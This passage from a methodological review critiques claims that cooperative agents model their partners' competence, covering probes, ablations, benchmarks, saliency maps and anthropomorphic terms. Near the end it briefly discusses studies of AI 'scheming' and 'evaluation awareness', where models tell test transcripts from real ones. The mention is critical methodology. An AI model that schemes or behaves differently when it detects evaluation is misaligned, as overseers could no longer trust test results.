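The agent never has this average, since it chooses each action from $h_t$ alone. Averaging can also produce an estimate of the partner that the agent itself never makes. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the partner has just moved and 0 otherwise, and the agent remembers nothing else about its partner. A partner with a delay of 1 moves on half of all steps, and one with a delay of 9 moves on a tenth of them. A probe that read one state could tell these two partners apart 70% of the time. The average over 100 steps would be about 0.5 for the first partner and 0.1 for the second, so a probe that read the average would almost never be wrong.

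The average also becomes more precise as it covers more steps. Accuracy could therefore rise throughout the episode even if the agent forgot each of its partner's moves one step later, so the rise is not evidence that the agent was accumulating information.

Random numbers are too weak a baseline to correct for this because they contain no information about the kitchen. An untrained GRU given the same recordings, with its states averaged in the same way, would be a much better baseline. The single-partner agent is the closest to such a control in the published data. Its training did not reward distinguishing fast partners from slow ones, yet probes on its hidden states also beat the random baseline. Only the full agent's lead over the single-partner agent can be attributed to training with varied partners.

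Some of that lead may come from the full agent's own orders. The agent gave each partner more of the job that suited that partner, so any trace of those orders in the agent's hidden state would help a probe predict the partner's delays. An agent that used a timer would have the same trace in its hidden state.

The researchers put 16 of each partner's episodes in the training set and the other four in the test set, so the probes were trained on every partner they were tested on. This overlap is a smaller problem here than in most studies, because a probe can recognise a partner only by its two delays. A probe could still have memorised 46 separate cases instead of learning a scale from fast to slow, and testing it on partners left out of its training set would reveal this. Some of the 46 partners may also have been familiar to the agent itself. The listed test values allow 25 combinations,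 so at least 21 of these partners had delays from outside that list.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also drew UMAP plots of the hidden states, coloured by the partner's difference in speed. The full agent's plots looked the most orderly and the non-influential agent's the least. These plots use averages over the last 50 steps, so they share the probes' main weakness.

Even better probes would not show whether the agent uses the information they find. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a gap between what probes detect and what a model uses for a trait much like competence. It studies a language model that has to infer its partner's expertise over the course of a conversation. Probes read expertise best in the early layers, but replacing that information there hardly changed the model's later processing. The same replacement past the middle of the network had more than ten times the effect,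 although probes there could barely detect expertise. The experiment used one model and artificial conversations, and a GRU agent has far fewer layers in which such a gap could arise. Still, the kitchen study provides no evidence against such a gap, because the researchers never changed a hidden state.

### Taking away control of the jobs

The evidence for the second half of the paper's title, "But Only When It Matters", comes from the non-influential agent, which could not assign jobs. The study found less about the partner to decode from this agent, as expected if agents build partner models because they have to assign jobs.

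A theorem by Yamin and colleagues gives good reason to expect this. It shows that in certain situations a near-optimal agent's memory must distinguish its partners, and control over jobs creates such a situation. The theorem holds even if the agent doesn't update its beliefs rationally or have a dedicated place for them. Control over jobs was therefore a good thing to vary, and varying it gives stronger evidence about what causes partner modelling than finding a partner model in one agent would.

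But the non-influential agent also saw different evidence. Since it could not give orders, its partner did one job and then changed to the other, apparently halfway through each episode. (The appendix has "halfway through training", but in a sentence about single episodes.) The agent therefore could not have learned anything about its partner's speed at the second job during the first 200 of the 400 steps. If there were five equally common delays, even a perfect observer could name only one of the partner's two delays during those steps and would have to guess the other, so its average accuracy would be at most 60%. The full agent could try its partner at both jobs within the first few dozen steps.

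The ranking of the agents suggests that this matters. Mon-Williams and colleagues could decode less from the non-influential agent than from the single-partner agent, a result they call striking. A missing incentive cannot explain this result, because the single-partner agent had no use for a scale of partner speeds either. Two other differences could explain it. The single-partner agent gave orders, which leave traces in memory, and it could see its partner at both jobs early on. The same differences presumably account for part of the gap between the full and the non-influential agent.

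An observation in the appendix supports the incentive explanation more directly. The researchers set the ego agent's delay to 2 after trying other speeds. Slower agents failed to learn a good policy, and faster ones settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner, even though they could still assign jobs. This makes sense, because a cook that is quicker than nearly everybody loses little by ignoring what its partner is good at.

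The same observation limits the main result, because partner-dependent behaviour appeared at a speed the researchers had chosen to produce it. They do not report how wide the range of suitable speeds is, so a designer who builds a recurrent agent for another task cannot assume that the speed will fall within it.

### The switch at step 300

For the second experiment, the researchers trained new agents on episodes of 600 steps. In half of them, a different partner took over at a random point between steps 180 and 420. In the test, which used three kitchens, the agent started with a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving. At step 300, a partner that was slow at preparing and fast at serving took over, and the researchers reset neither the kitchen nor the agent's hidden state.

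Soup production fell after the switch and then recovered. The partner spent most of its time preparing before step 300 and most of it serving afterwards. The hidden states also moved from the region typical of episodes with the first kind of partner to the region typical of episodes with the second.

The agent clearly did not keep to the assignment that had worked in the first half. But an agent that only timed its partner's pauses would recover too. The newcomer's long pauses between actions while preparing would set off the timer, and the agent would send the newcomer to serve, where it is fast. An agent with a very short memory would also recover quickly, as it would after any unannounced swap.

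The test also ran the switch in only one direction, so an agent that always sent its partner to prepare early in the episode and to serve later would produce the same averages. This explanation is unlikely, because such an agent would have done badly in training, but running the switch in the other direction would rule it out.

The production curve is too coarse to show when the agent responded. The researchers estimated the production rate at each step from the 25 steps on either side, so the curve can start to fall at step 275, before anything has happened. The agent's individual orders would show how many of the newcomer's pauses it saw before changing the assignment.

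The switch also does not establish that any record the agent keeps is about the partner rather than the job, because no job became slower for both cooks.

### Agents that cannot see their partner

The third experiment used "blind" ego agents, which received only their own position, the direction they were facing and the object they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it acted at random instead of following its trained policy. The researchers tested each agent in five kitchens with six partners, three of which acted at random at most 10% of the time and three at least 90% of the time.

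| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| GRU, trained with partners of varied competence | 9.43 |
| GRU, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Memoryless | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the first agent developed internal representations of its partners' competence. They do not report probing the agent's hidden states, so the claim depends on these averages.

The memoryless agent's score provides little information about partners. When this blind agent stands empty-handed beside the pot, it cannot tell whether it has just added the third onion or has yet to fetch the first, so it would have trouble cooking even if all partners behaved identically.

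The gap between the two GRU agents is more interesting, but agents that ignored their partners could also produce it. If the single-partner agent had learned to leave the onions to a reliable cook, it might deliver 11.6 soups with each of the three reliable partners and none with the other three, which averages 5.8. An agent that fetched most of the onions itself, whoever its partner was, might deliver about 9.4 with all six. These splits are hypothetical, but they would give the published averages without any adaptation. The researchers expected the blind agent to do more of the preparing with weak partners, and they refer readers to the supplementary material for a breakdown. Counting the onions the blind agent itself put in the pot with each partner would test that expectation directly.

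A blind agent can learn something about its partner. If it takes a dish to the pot and comes away with soup, somebody must have filled the pot. But it could fetch onions whenever it finds no soup, without remembering how its partner did before.

The partner had only one job in this experiment, so the agents had no jobs to assign. If the blind agents modelled their partners, control over assignments is not necessary for partner modelling, and the paper's main conclusion would need a broader account of what makes a partner matter to an agent.

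In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues accept the blind result as evidence of implicit partner modelling. Their own experiments give reason for doubt, because their teams scored almost as well without observations by settling into fixed patterns. The kitchen partners did not change during the ego agent's training, so they could not have helped form such a pattern. But the ego agent could still have found a routine that works well enough with most of them.

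### One training run out of five

For the first two experiments, the researchers trained five agents of each kind in each kitchen, from different random starts, and kept the one with the highest average reward at the end of training. They wanted to avoid runs that had gone wrong by chance. The results therefore describe the best of five agents, not a typical one.

Choosing the best run can also distort comparisons, because it favours methods whose results vary more. Suppose two methods both produce agents that average 10 soups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The best of five runs will average about 11.2 soups for the first method and 13.5 for the second. The appendix lists which run the researchers kept for every kind of agent except the non-influential one. If they trained that agent only once, part of its deficit may be bad luck.

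The published confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty. They reflect variation between episodes with the agents the researchers kept, only one of each kind per kitchen.

A fairer comparison may need no new training. The researchers could compare recurrent and memoryless agents in matched pairs, as Tessera and colleagues did in their audit. Five runs per kitchen would be just enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the recurrent agent won all five pairs, which would give the lowest possible $p$-value, $1/2^5 \approx 0.03$.

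Three of the kitchen study's researchers used stricter methods in later work. For *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas tested 20 training runs of each method and measured every score against that of an oracle given all the agents' goals. They found that a component trained to predict a teammate's actions helped less when the agent already had more information about the teammate's goals. The study did not retest the kitchen result. In its foraging game, for example, the ego agent and its teammate always had the same skill level, while their goals varied.

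### The stated limits and the proposed transplant

Mon-Williams and colleagues name two main limitations. They used only one environment, although they are confident that the results will carry over to others. They also looked only at simple representations, whereas people can model how a partner sees them.

The study proposes a further experiment, in which an agent starts a new episode with the final hidden state from an earlier one. If the agent then adapts to the same partner faster than an agent that starts with a blank state, the earlier state must contain reusable information.

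This would be the first intervention on these agents' hidden states, and it would be easy to run. But the whole state contains more than an estimate of the partner. Outdated memories of the kitchen could slow the agent down and hide a real benefit, or the agent might benefit from a state from any earlier episode, whichever partner it came from. Comparing two transplants would therefore be more useful, one from an episode with a partner who had the same delays as the current partner and one from an episode with a partner who had the opposite delays. Both states should come from the same kitchen, with the partner on the same job at the end. If the agent uses an estimate of its partner's speed, it should make better first assignments after the matching transplant than after the opposite one.

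The partner's last pause should also be the same length in both earlier episodes. Otherwise the experiment could transfer only a memory of that pause. Partners that work at different speeds on that job can't meet this condition if their delays are constant, which is another reason to change how the partners pause.

### The smallest set of further experiments

The existing agents and recordings, if the researchers kept them, would be enough to close some of the gaps. Retraining would not take much computing either, since all the training for the original three experiments took 225 hours on A100 graphics processors.

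1. Report every training run, including those of the non-influential agent, and plot job assignments separately for partners whose delays are both short or both long. If the agent still gives such partners their faster job, a timer cannot explain its behaviour.

2. Retrain the agents with partners whose pauses vary at random around an average, so that a partner who is fast on the whole sometimes pauses for a long time. Leave some combinations of averages out of training, such as fast at both jobs. Include an oracle agent, and train a non-influential agent whose partner changes jobs as often as the full agent's partner does.

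3. Probe the new agents on single hidden states. While recording, let the same random schedule set the partner's job for every agent, so that all of them see equal evidence and their own orders reveal nothing. Hold out whole partners, and give an untrained GRU the same recordings. If the full agent still leads the non-influential one, the incentive to assign jobs is the likely cause.

4. Slow down one job for both cooks in some episodes, and only for the partner in others, after giving the ego agent a few turns at that job itself. Then let both cooks change to a different kitchen where the job runs at its normal speed. The agent should expect the job to stay slow there only if the partner was the cause.

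5. Replace the part of the hidden state that encodes the partner's speeds with the same part from an episode with the opposite kind of partner, matching the current job and the latest pause. The agent should change its assignment, and change it back as it watches the real partner work.

6. For the blind agents, count the onions that the agent adds with each partner, and compare its choices after identical recent visits to the pot but different earlier ones. If only the latest visit matters, the agent is reacting to the pot and has no lasting estimate of its partner.

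## Language-model agents that describe or predict their partner

A tester has to study a recurrent agent's behaviour and hidden states to find out what it has learned about its partner. The tester can also question an agent directly if it is built on a language model. Such an agent takes a written account of the situation as input and writes its next action, often after some reasoning, so its output can include a statement that its partner is a slow server.

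An agent's statements about its partner can be misleading. The agent may describe its partner correctly but then act as it would with an unfamiliar partner, or it may choose a partner because of something it never mentions, such as the partner's name.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

"Theory of mind" usually means the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) apply the term to behaviour and distinguish two kinds. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, measured by prediction error. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent, measured by regret.

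The first test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1, so an agent that chose at random would have an average regret of 1 per round.

| Agent | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner that keeps a table of results | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
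| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played hardly better than chance. A later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.238 when the prompt gave it the opponent's actual next move. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, played well but predicted badly. These models are now old and their scores don't represent current models, but the results show that a model can be good at either prediction or play without being good at the other.

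Riemer and colleagues point out that an agent can adapt well without an explicit model of its partner. In this game, a win-stay, lose-shift agent that tries the moves in turn finds the best response within three rounds, so an agent with low regret may still be using such a shortcut.

### Belief questions and household tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Small teams of agents work in a simulated house, where each agent can enter only some rooms, knows some facts that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. After each episode, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could solve when everyone had all the facts.

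The study tested seven models, with three runs per task. On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three runs, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 45% is an average over single runs. The table scores tasks and belief questions the same way, averaged over the seven models.

| | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
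| Tasks solved, single run | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Belief questions correct, single run | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 5.7% | 0% |
| Belief questions correct in all three runs | 6.1% | 16.4% |

On the standard set there is no gap on average. The program that generated the hard set used examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selection lowered task success without lowering accuracy on the belief questions, so the size of the gap on the hard set partly reflects how the researchers built it.

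Their audit of 40 failures is more informative. They traced 37 to poor coordination. In seven, an agent had a fact its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent finished a job but never told the teammate who needed to know. All these failures concern what partners know and where they can go, rather than how well they do a job.

### Does predicting the partner help?

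Asking an agent to predict its partner may also change how it acts. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, studied this with 1,000 tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark in which a simulated human and a robot do household jobs together. The same language model controlled both. Each had to find the objects, saw only its own surroundings and could not send messages. The researchers switched three features on and off:

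- Partner's state: while both are in the same room, each agent sees what the other is doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.
- Object knowledge: while both are in the same room, each learns the position and condition of every object the other knows about, with no sign of where the information came from.
- Prediction: before choosing its own action, each agent writes down what it expects its partner to do next.

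They ran all eight combinations with four models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without prediction, followed by the percentage with it.

| Information shared | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
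| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. In the other, success rose by 1.9 points, which is less than the standard error. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparisons are not independent because they share models and tasks. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. Prediction also lowered success in all four further comparisons, in which the two Llama models had complete information about the house.

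The agents mentioned their partners in 10% to 53% of planning steps when the prompt didn't ask for predictions, and in 55% to 100% when it did. Without the request, models that mentioned their partners more often also solved more tasks, but with it, mentions were a poor guide to whether an agent was coordinating well.

Many of the correct predictions also required less foresight than they seemed to. An agent often plans while its partner is in the middle of an action, so the researchers first accepted a prediction if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. An agent that sees its partner walking can meet this standard without anticipating anything. When only the next action counted, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by more than a third on average. Even with complete information about the house, the Llama models were wrong more than half the time.

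Tests of whether an agent models its partner's competence have a similar problem. An agent that writes "my partner is struggling to serve" may be reporting only what it sees at that moment, without estimating how the partner will serve next time.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that prediction makes agents commit too early, for example leaving a job undone because they expect their partner to do it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. As shared information raised the robot's lenient accuracy from 27.9% to 49.0%, the performance loss from prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The Llama models did not show this pattern.

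Asking for predictions may also have hurt performance for reasons that have less to do with partners. The prediction prompt was longer because it listed everything the partner could do. The agents also had the same limit of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) per step whether or not they had to write a prediction, so writing one left less room for planning their own action. A control condition that asked for an equally long prediction about something irrelevant would show how much the extra reading and writing hurts performance.

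Shared information was more useful than prediction. Every model moved objects unnecessarily less often when it could see its partner's state. For DeepSeek, these moves fell from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions. Part of this benefit may come from seeing more, because the same feature let each agent see whatever its partner could see. Sharing object knowledge shortened episodes by up to 25%. However, sharing object knowledge alone made the smallest model less successful, perhaps because that model couldn't tell that its partner had moved the objects.

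The study did not vary competence. Only the human could clean, fill or switch on objects, which probably helps explain why the human usually kept working after the robot had finished. But this difference in ability was the same in every episode, so the agents had nothing to learn about it from experience.

### Systems that benefit from a partner model

Other researchers report that explicit partner models help language-model agents. Whether this is evidence that the agents model a partner's competence depends on what each system estimates and what its ablation removes.

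The trait ratings tested by Abdurahman and colleagues come closest. After each interaction, the agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on four traits related to warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four related to competence, such as reliability. In the stag hunt, the agent's payoff fell 65% short of the best possible without the ratings and 15% short with them. The ratings raised the agent's F1 score for judging cooperation from 0.52 to 0.81 but hardly changed how accurately it judged competence. The higher payoff therefore probably came more from information about cooperation than from information about competence.

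To check whether the content of the ratings mattered, the researchers had one model write them for another. In the party game Werewolf, where players try to identify secret enemies, GPT-4o-mini agents scored 25.3 without ratings, 29.5 with their own and 36.5 with ratings by Qwen3-8B, which distinguished more sharply between players. The last two conditions both included ratings, so the presence of ratings alone does not explain the difference between their scores. But the agents' votes followed the ratings of maliciousness and trustworthiness, which measure warmth rather than competence.

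In a coding task, where competence should matter more, the same agents scored 51.2 without ratings, 53.3 with their own and 52.8 with Qwen's. The two models rated coders similarly, so this comparison can't show whether the agents used the competence ratings. A better ablation would leave the ratings unchanged but swap the partners' names. If the agents then gave work to the wrong teammates, they must have been using the ratings.

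Goel and colleagues estimate a partner's "skill" in Overcooked, by which they mean the subtask the partner is doing now, such as chopping, and not how well it does it. Their agent can use this estimate in two ways: the language model reads it in the prompt, and a separate rule uses it to interrupt outdated plans. With one group of partners in an open kitchen, the average rewards were:

| Version | Reward |
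|---|---|
| Neither use | 1,080 |
| Estimate in the prompt only | 1,190 |
| Interruption only | 1,405 |
| Both | 1,533 |

Using the estimate only to trigger interruptions beat using it only in the prompt in seven of nine settings, although rewards varied widely and the version that did neither was best in one setting. Because the language model never reads the estimate in the interruption-only version, this ablation separates use of the estimate from the effect of added text. But the designers wrote the interruption rule, so the result does not show that a language model would itself connect the estimate to the need to interrupt. Replanning every ten steps, whatever the partner did, earned almost as much (1,490) but took 43 replans per episode instead of two, so the estimate's main benefit was avoiding needless replanning.

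*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many steps ahead a partner reasons. An order-0 agent responds to the situation without predicting its partner. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice. Two agents of order 0 both switch every time and never score. Two agents of order 1 each expect the other to switch, so neither does, and they never score. An agent of order 0 paired with one of order 1 scores the maximum of 75, since exactly one of them switches.

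These fixed pairs serve as the ablation. Two agents of order 2 do more reasoning about each other than a pair of orders 0 and 1, yet they scored 0 when they could see only the previous round. More reasoning about a partner therefore helps only if it suits that partner. The adaptive agent uses whichever order has made the fewest wrong predictions about its partner so far. It scored 70 to 75 with every fixed partner, but two adaptive agents scored 0 together because they kept adjusting at the same time. Their score rose to 68 when they chose orders at random, with higher probabilities for those that had predicted well.

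This is good evidence that the adaptive agent benefits from information about its partner, but that information is about how the partner reasons, not what it can do, since all the partners were equally able to choose A or B.

### Changing the record and keeping the transcript

A more direct way to test whether an agent models its partner's competence is to change only the partner's record of success. This version of the partner swap is easy with a language-model agent because the tester can edit the text that serves as the agent's memory.

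1. Write a transcript in which partners A and B have each done ten tasks of the same kind. A succeeded at nine and B at three. List the outcomes one by one, so that the agent has to work out the success rates itself.
2. Make a second version with the two records exchanged. Keep the names, messages and order of tasks the same, and let both partners succeed at their last task in both versions, so that remembering only the latest outcome is no help.
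3. In one copy of each version, ask which partner is more likely to succeed at the next task. In a separate copy, tell the agent to assign that task. The copies have to be separate because asking for a prediction can change what an agent does.

The agent should not be able to check the partners' work. If the transcript shows a correct sum by B but marks it as a failure, the agent may respond to the contradiction instead of the record.

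For each kind of answer, the effect of the record is the probability of choosing A when A has the better record, minus the probability of choosing A when B has it. Suppose the agent names A as the better partner 95% of the time when A has the better record and 5% of the time when B does, but gives A the task 60% and 50% of the time. The effect is 0.90 on the agent's stated judgment and only 0.10 on its choice of who gets the task. A small effect on the stated judgment and a large effect on the choice would mean that the agent acts on a record that its description leaves out.

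The tester should also swap the partners' names while leaving the records in place, since agents may respond to names. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 language models hand parts of their tasks to one another. The models chose others from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. Some companies' models may be better, so the tester would have to swap the names to find out whether they affect the choice.

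The same study gives some evidence that agents use records of competence. When the models knew only one another's names, 14.2% of handovers went to the model with the best record at the required skill. This share rose to 29.5% when they could look up each model's past success rates, and to 20.8% when the prompt also contained this information from the start. Profiles based on public descriptions lowered the share to 7.5%, so adding text about partners was not enough to raise it. Overall task quality hardly changed, so a tester who checked only final results would have missed the effect.

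Supplying the record also avoids the risk that agents gathering their own evidence will settle on one partner too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent give each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The agent saw both peers' results so far. In many of the 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, and it was often the worse one.

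The agents may still have used the record, since even after 25 questions each, the better peer would be ahead only about 72% of the time. Their mistake was to stop testing the other peer so early. When agents build their own records, an agent that uses its evidence well may still look incompetent because it gathered so little.

Even if the statement and the assignment both follow the record, the statement may play no part in the choice. To test this, the tester can keep the record unchanged, replace the agent's written view that A is more reliable with the opposite view, and let the agent continue. If the agent then gives the task to B, it relies on the written view. If it still chooses A, it probably relies directly on the record rather than on its description of the partner.

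## Describing the agent without claiming more than the tests show

Suppose an agent starts an episode by sending its partner to prepare ingredients, and the partner's first four deliveries of onions to the pot are late. From then on, the agent assigns preparation to its partner less often and fetches most of the onions itself. One researcher writes, "It realised its partner was slow and took over." Another writes, "Its rate of assigning preparation fell after four late deliveries."

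Both sentences fit the recording, but the first implies more than the recording shows. It implies that the agent believes slowness is a lasting trait of the partner, though the evidence is only four late deliveries. Readers will also assume that the agent took over because of that belief. And "realised" implies that the agent became aware of something it had previously missed.

If "belief" means only an internal estimate that can be wrong, then probes, partner swaps and changes of kitchen can provide evidence about whether an agent has a belief about its partner's competence. Interventions on the hidden state can provide evidence about whether the agent acts on that belief. None of these tests detects awareness. An agent that changes its partner's job after any long pause could look the same in a recording, and it would be wrong to describe that agent as having such a belief, acting on it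 or being aware of it.

The second sentence also needs care, because the researcher picked out the late deliveries from many things that happened before the rate fell. If the agent stops ordering preparation at about that point in every episode, the late deliveries were irrelevant. A tester can check by rerunning the episode from a saved point with on-time deliveries. If the rate then stays up, the tester can replace "after" with "because of".

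### Names and video clips

Stories like the first one often start with the names that programmers give to parts of a program. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what needs to be proved. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out part of understanding. He admitted to making these mistakes himself, according to Paine's short appreciation of his paper (2009), which has the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

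Research on partners uses many names that can suggest more than the tests show, including "opponent network", "character embedding" and "theory of mind". If He and colleagues' opponent network were called G0034 instead, it would be described as an extra set of units that receives statistics about the opponent and raises the score, and a reader would ask what the units compute.

The name of a test can mislead readers about what passing it shows. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes benchmarks that were named after skills such as reading comprehension but that programs could pass using statistical shortcuts. Similarly, a planner with almost no memory mostly passed the memory tests of Knott and colleagues.

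Even as shorthand, human-like terms can affect how experts think about their own systems. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) say that people automatically attribute human traits to technology, even when they have technical expertise. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They argue that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful but can limit what researchers think to try.

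A well-chosen video can be even more persuasive than a name. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and tosses a coin for each assignment. If its first eight tosses send the partner to prepare four times and then to serve four times, the agent will seem to have changed its mind. The probability of this sequence is $(1/2)^8 = 1/256$. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded 920 episodes with each recurrent agent in each kitchen. In that many episodes, the coin-tossing agent would produce this sequence 3.6 times on average and would have a 97% chance of producing it at least once.

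### Saliency maps read as reasons

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the regions that most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, measure how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. The map doesn't establish what the agent was thinking about, though people may read it that way because it comes from the network itself.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari video games. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps, spread across 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

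In a racing game, the bright region moved from the other cars to the counter when few cars were left to overtake, which the researchers explained by writing that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another explanation described a diver in a submarine game as "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. By contrast, the claim that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions was one of the three that were tested. The researchers put an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

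To make claims based on saliency maps testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in three parts: which features are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They tested some claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game redraw the screen. This avoids a weakness of saliency maps, which rely on altered images that the game would never produce.

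Their first test used Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at it. In one map the tunnel was bright, which seemed to confirm this. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness weakened if the bricks moved left and strengthened if they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which undermines the map as evidence of aiming. The agent may still have aimed at the tunnel, since the experiment did not measure where it sent the ball.

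The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. Changing the displayed score lowered the agent's reward by amounts that varied with the change, but the score stayed about as bright as before. The agent's play therefore depended on the displayed score, but the map didn't show how.

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether enemies became brighter as they got closer to the player. In recordings of normal play, one kind of map seemed to support this for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, distance had no detectable effect on the brightness of four of them. Recordings of a cook and its partner can contain similarly misleading correlations.

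These results come from one training method and two games, so they don't show that every explanation based on a saliency map is wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other experiments. They also warn that repeated changes would work poorly with recurrent agents, because these agents have memory. A tester should therefore reset such an agent to the same saved hidden state before each change.

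### What people see in an agent's play

People readily attribute character even to an agent that can only move around a room. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 participants play the game Coins with trained agents. Two players of different colours collect coins, and in the standard version every coin earns the collector one point. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

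The researchers made four agents by varying two settings. They trained some agents to increase only their own reward and others to balance it with the other player's. They made half of the agents clumsy by replacing each chosen action with probability 0.5. Participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed. In all three studies, they rated the agents that took account of the other player's reward as warmer and the agents whose actions were not replaced as more competent.

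These ratings predicted participants' preferences among agents better than their scores did. In the third study, participants could play another round with the same agent or alone, and those who had rated the agent as warmer were more likely to play with it again. Contrary to expectation, participants in the first two studies tended to prefer agents they considered less competent, and in the third their competence ratings did not predict their choice.

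But the participants' explanations went further than the game could justify. One wrote that an agent seemed to be "taunting me", and another called an agent "hateful and mean". The agents could not communicate, and the less popular ones took coins of any colour because their training had rewarded it. "Hateful" was therefore a poor explanation of these agents' behaviour, although "cold" summarised its effect on the other player fairly reliably.

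The ratings also don't show what the agents represented about the participants. An agent may seem competent to its partner without tracking the partner's competence, and McKee and colleagues did not test whether their agents distinguished one participant from another.

### The attempt to teach apes language

Researchers who taught apes to communicate in the 1960s and 1970s overestimated what the apes had learned. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) attributes this to several causes, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Without a full record of the signs she combined, nobody could tell whether this was a new name or a coincidence.

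The psychologist Herb Terrace set out to record every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's signing could also be explained without grammar, because repeating signs for food or tickles until a treat arrived would have worked just as well. One of his "sentences" was 16 signs long and asked for an orange over and over.

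Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. In one study, language models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from an evaluation, which the researchers called "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues point out that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, an agent whose hidden states differ between fast and slow partners may not be aware that its partner is slow.

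A single case can show that something happens, which is enough to refute a universal claim. For example, one confirmed episode in which an agent leaves a hopeless server at the hatch refutes the claim that it always reassigns slow partners. Establishing a tendency takes more than one case. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single case to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, which might be cheating or an honest mistake until it happens repeatedly.

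Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers are sometimes justified in publishing before they have run every control, because AI changes so quickly. They also accept that the comparison with apes does not hold here, because apes' abilities were not growing. The pace of change is a much weaker justification for studies of small recurrent agents, which take little compute to train and are easy to rerun with one detail changed.

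### When a mental term is justified

Morgan's canon is the traditional rule of caution in animal research. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that nobody should explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. In the kitchen, this means explaining the agent's behaviour by a timer rather than an estimate of the partner's speed whenever both fit the results.

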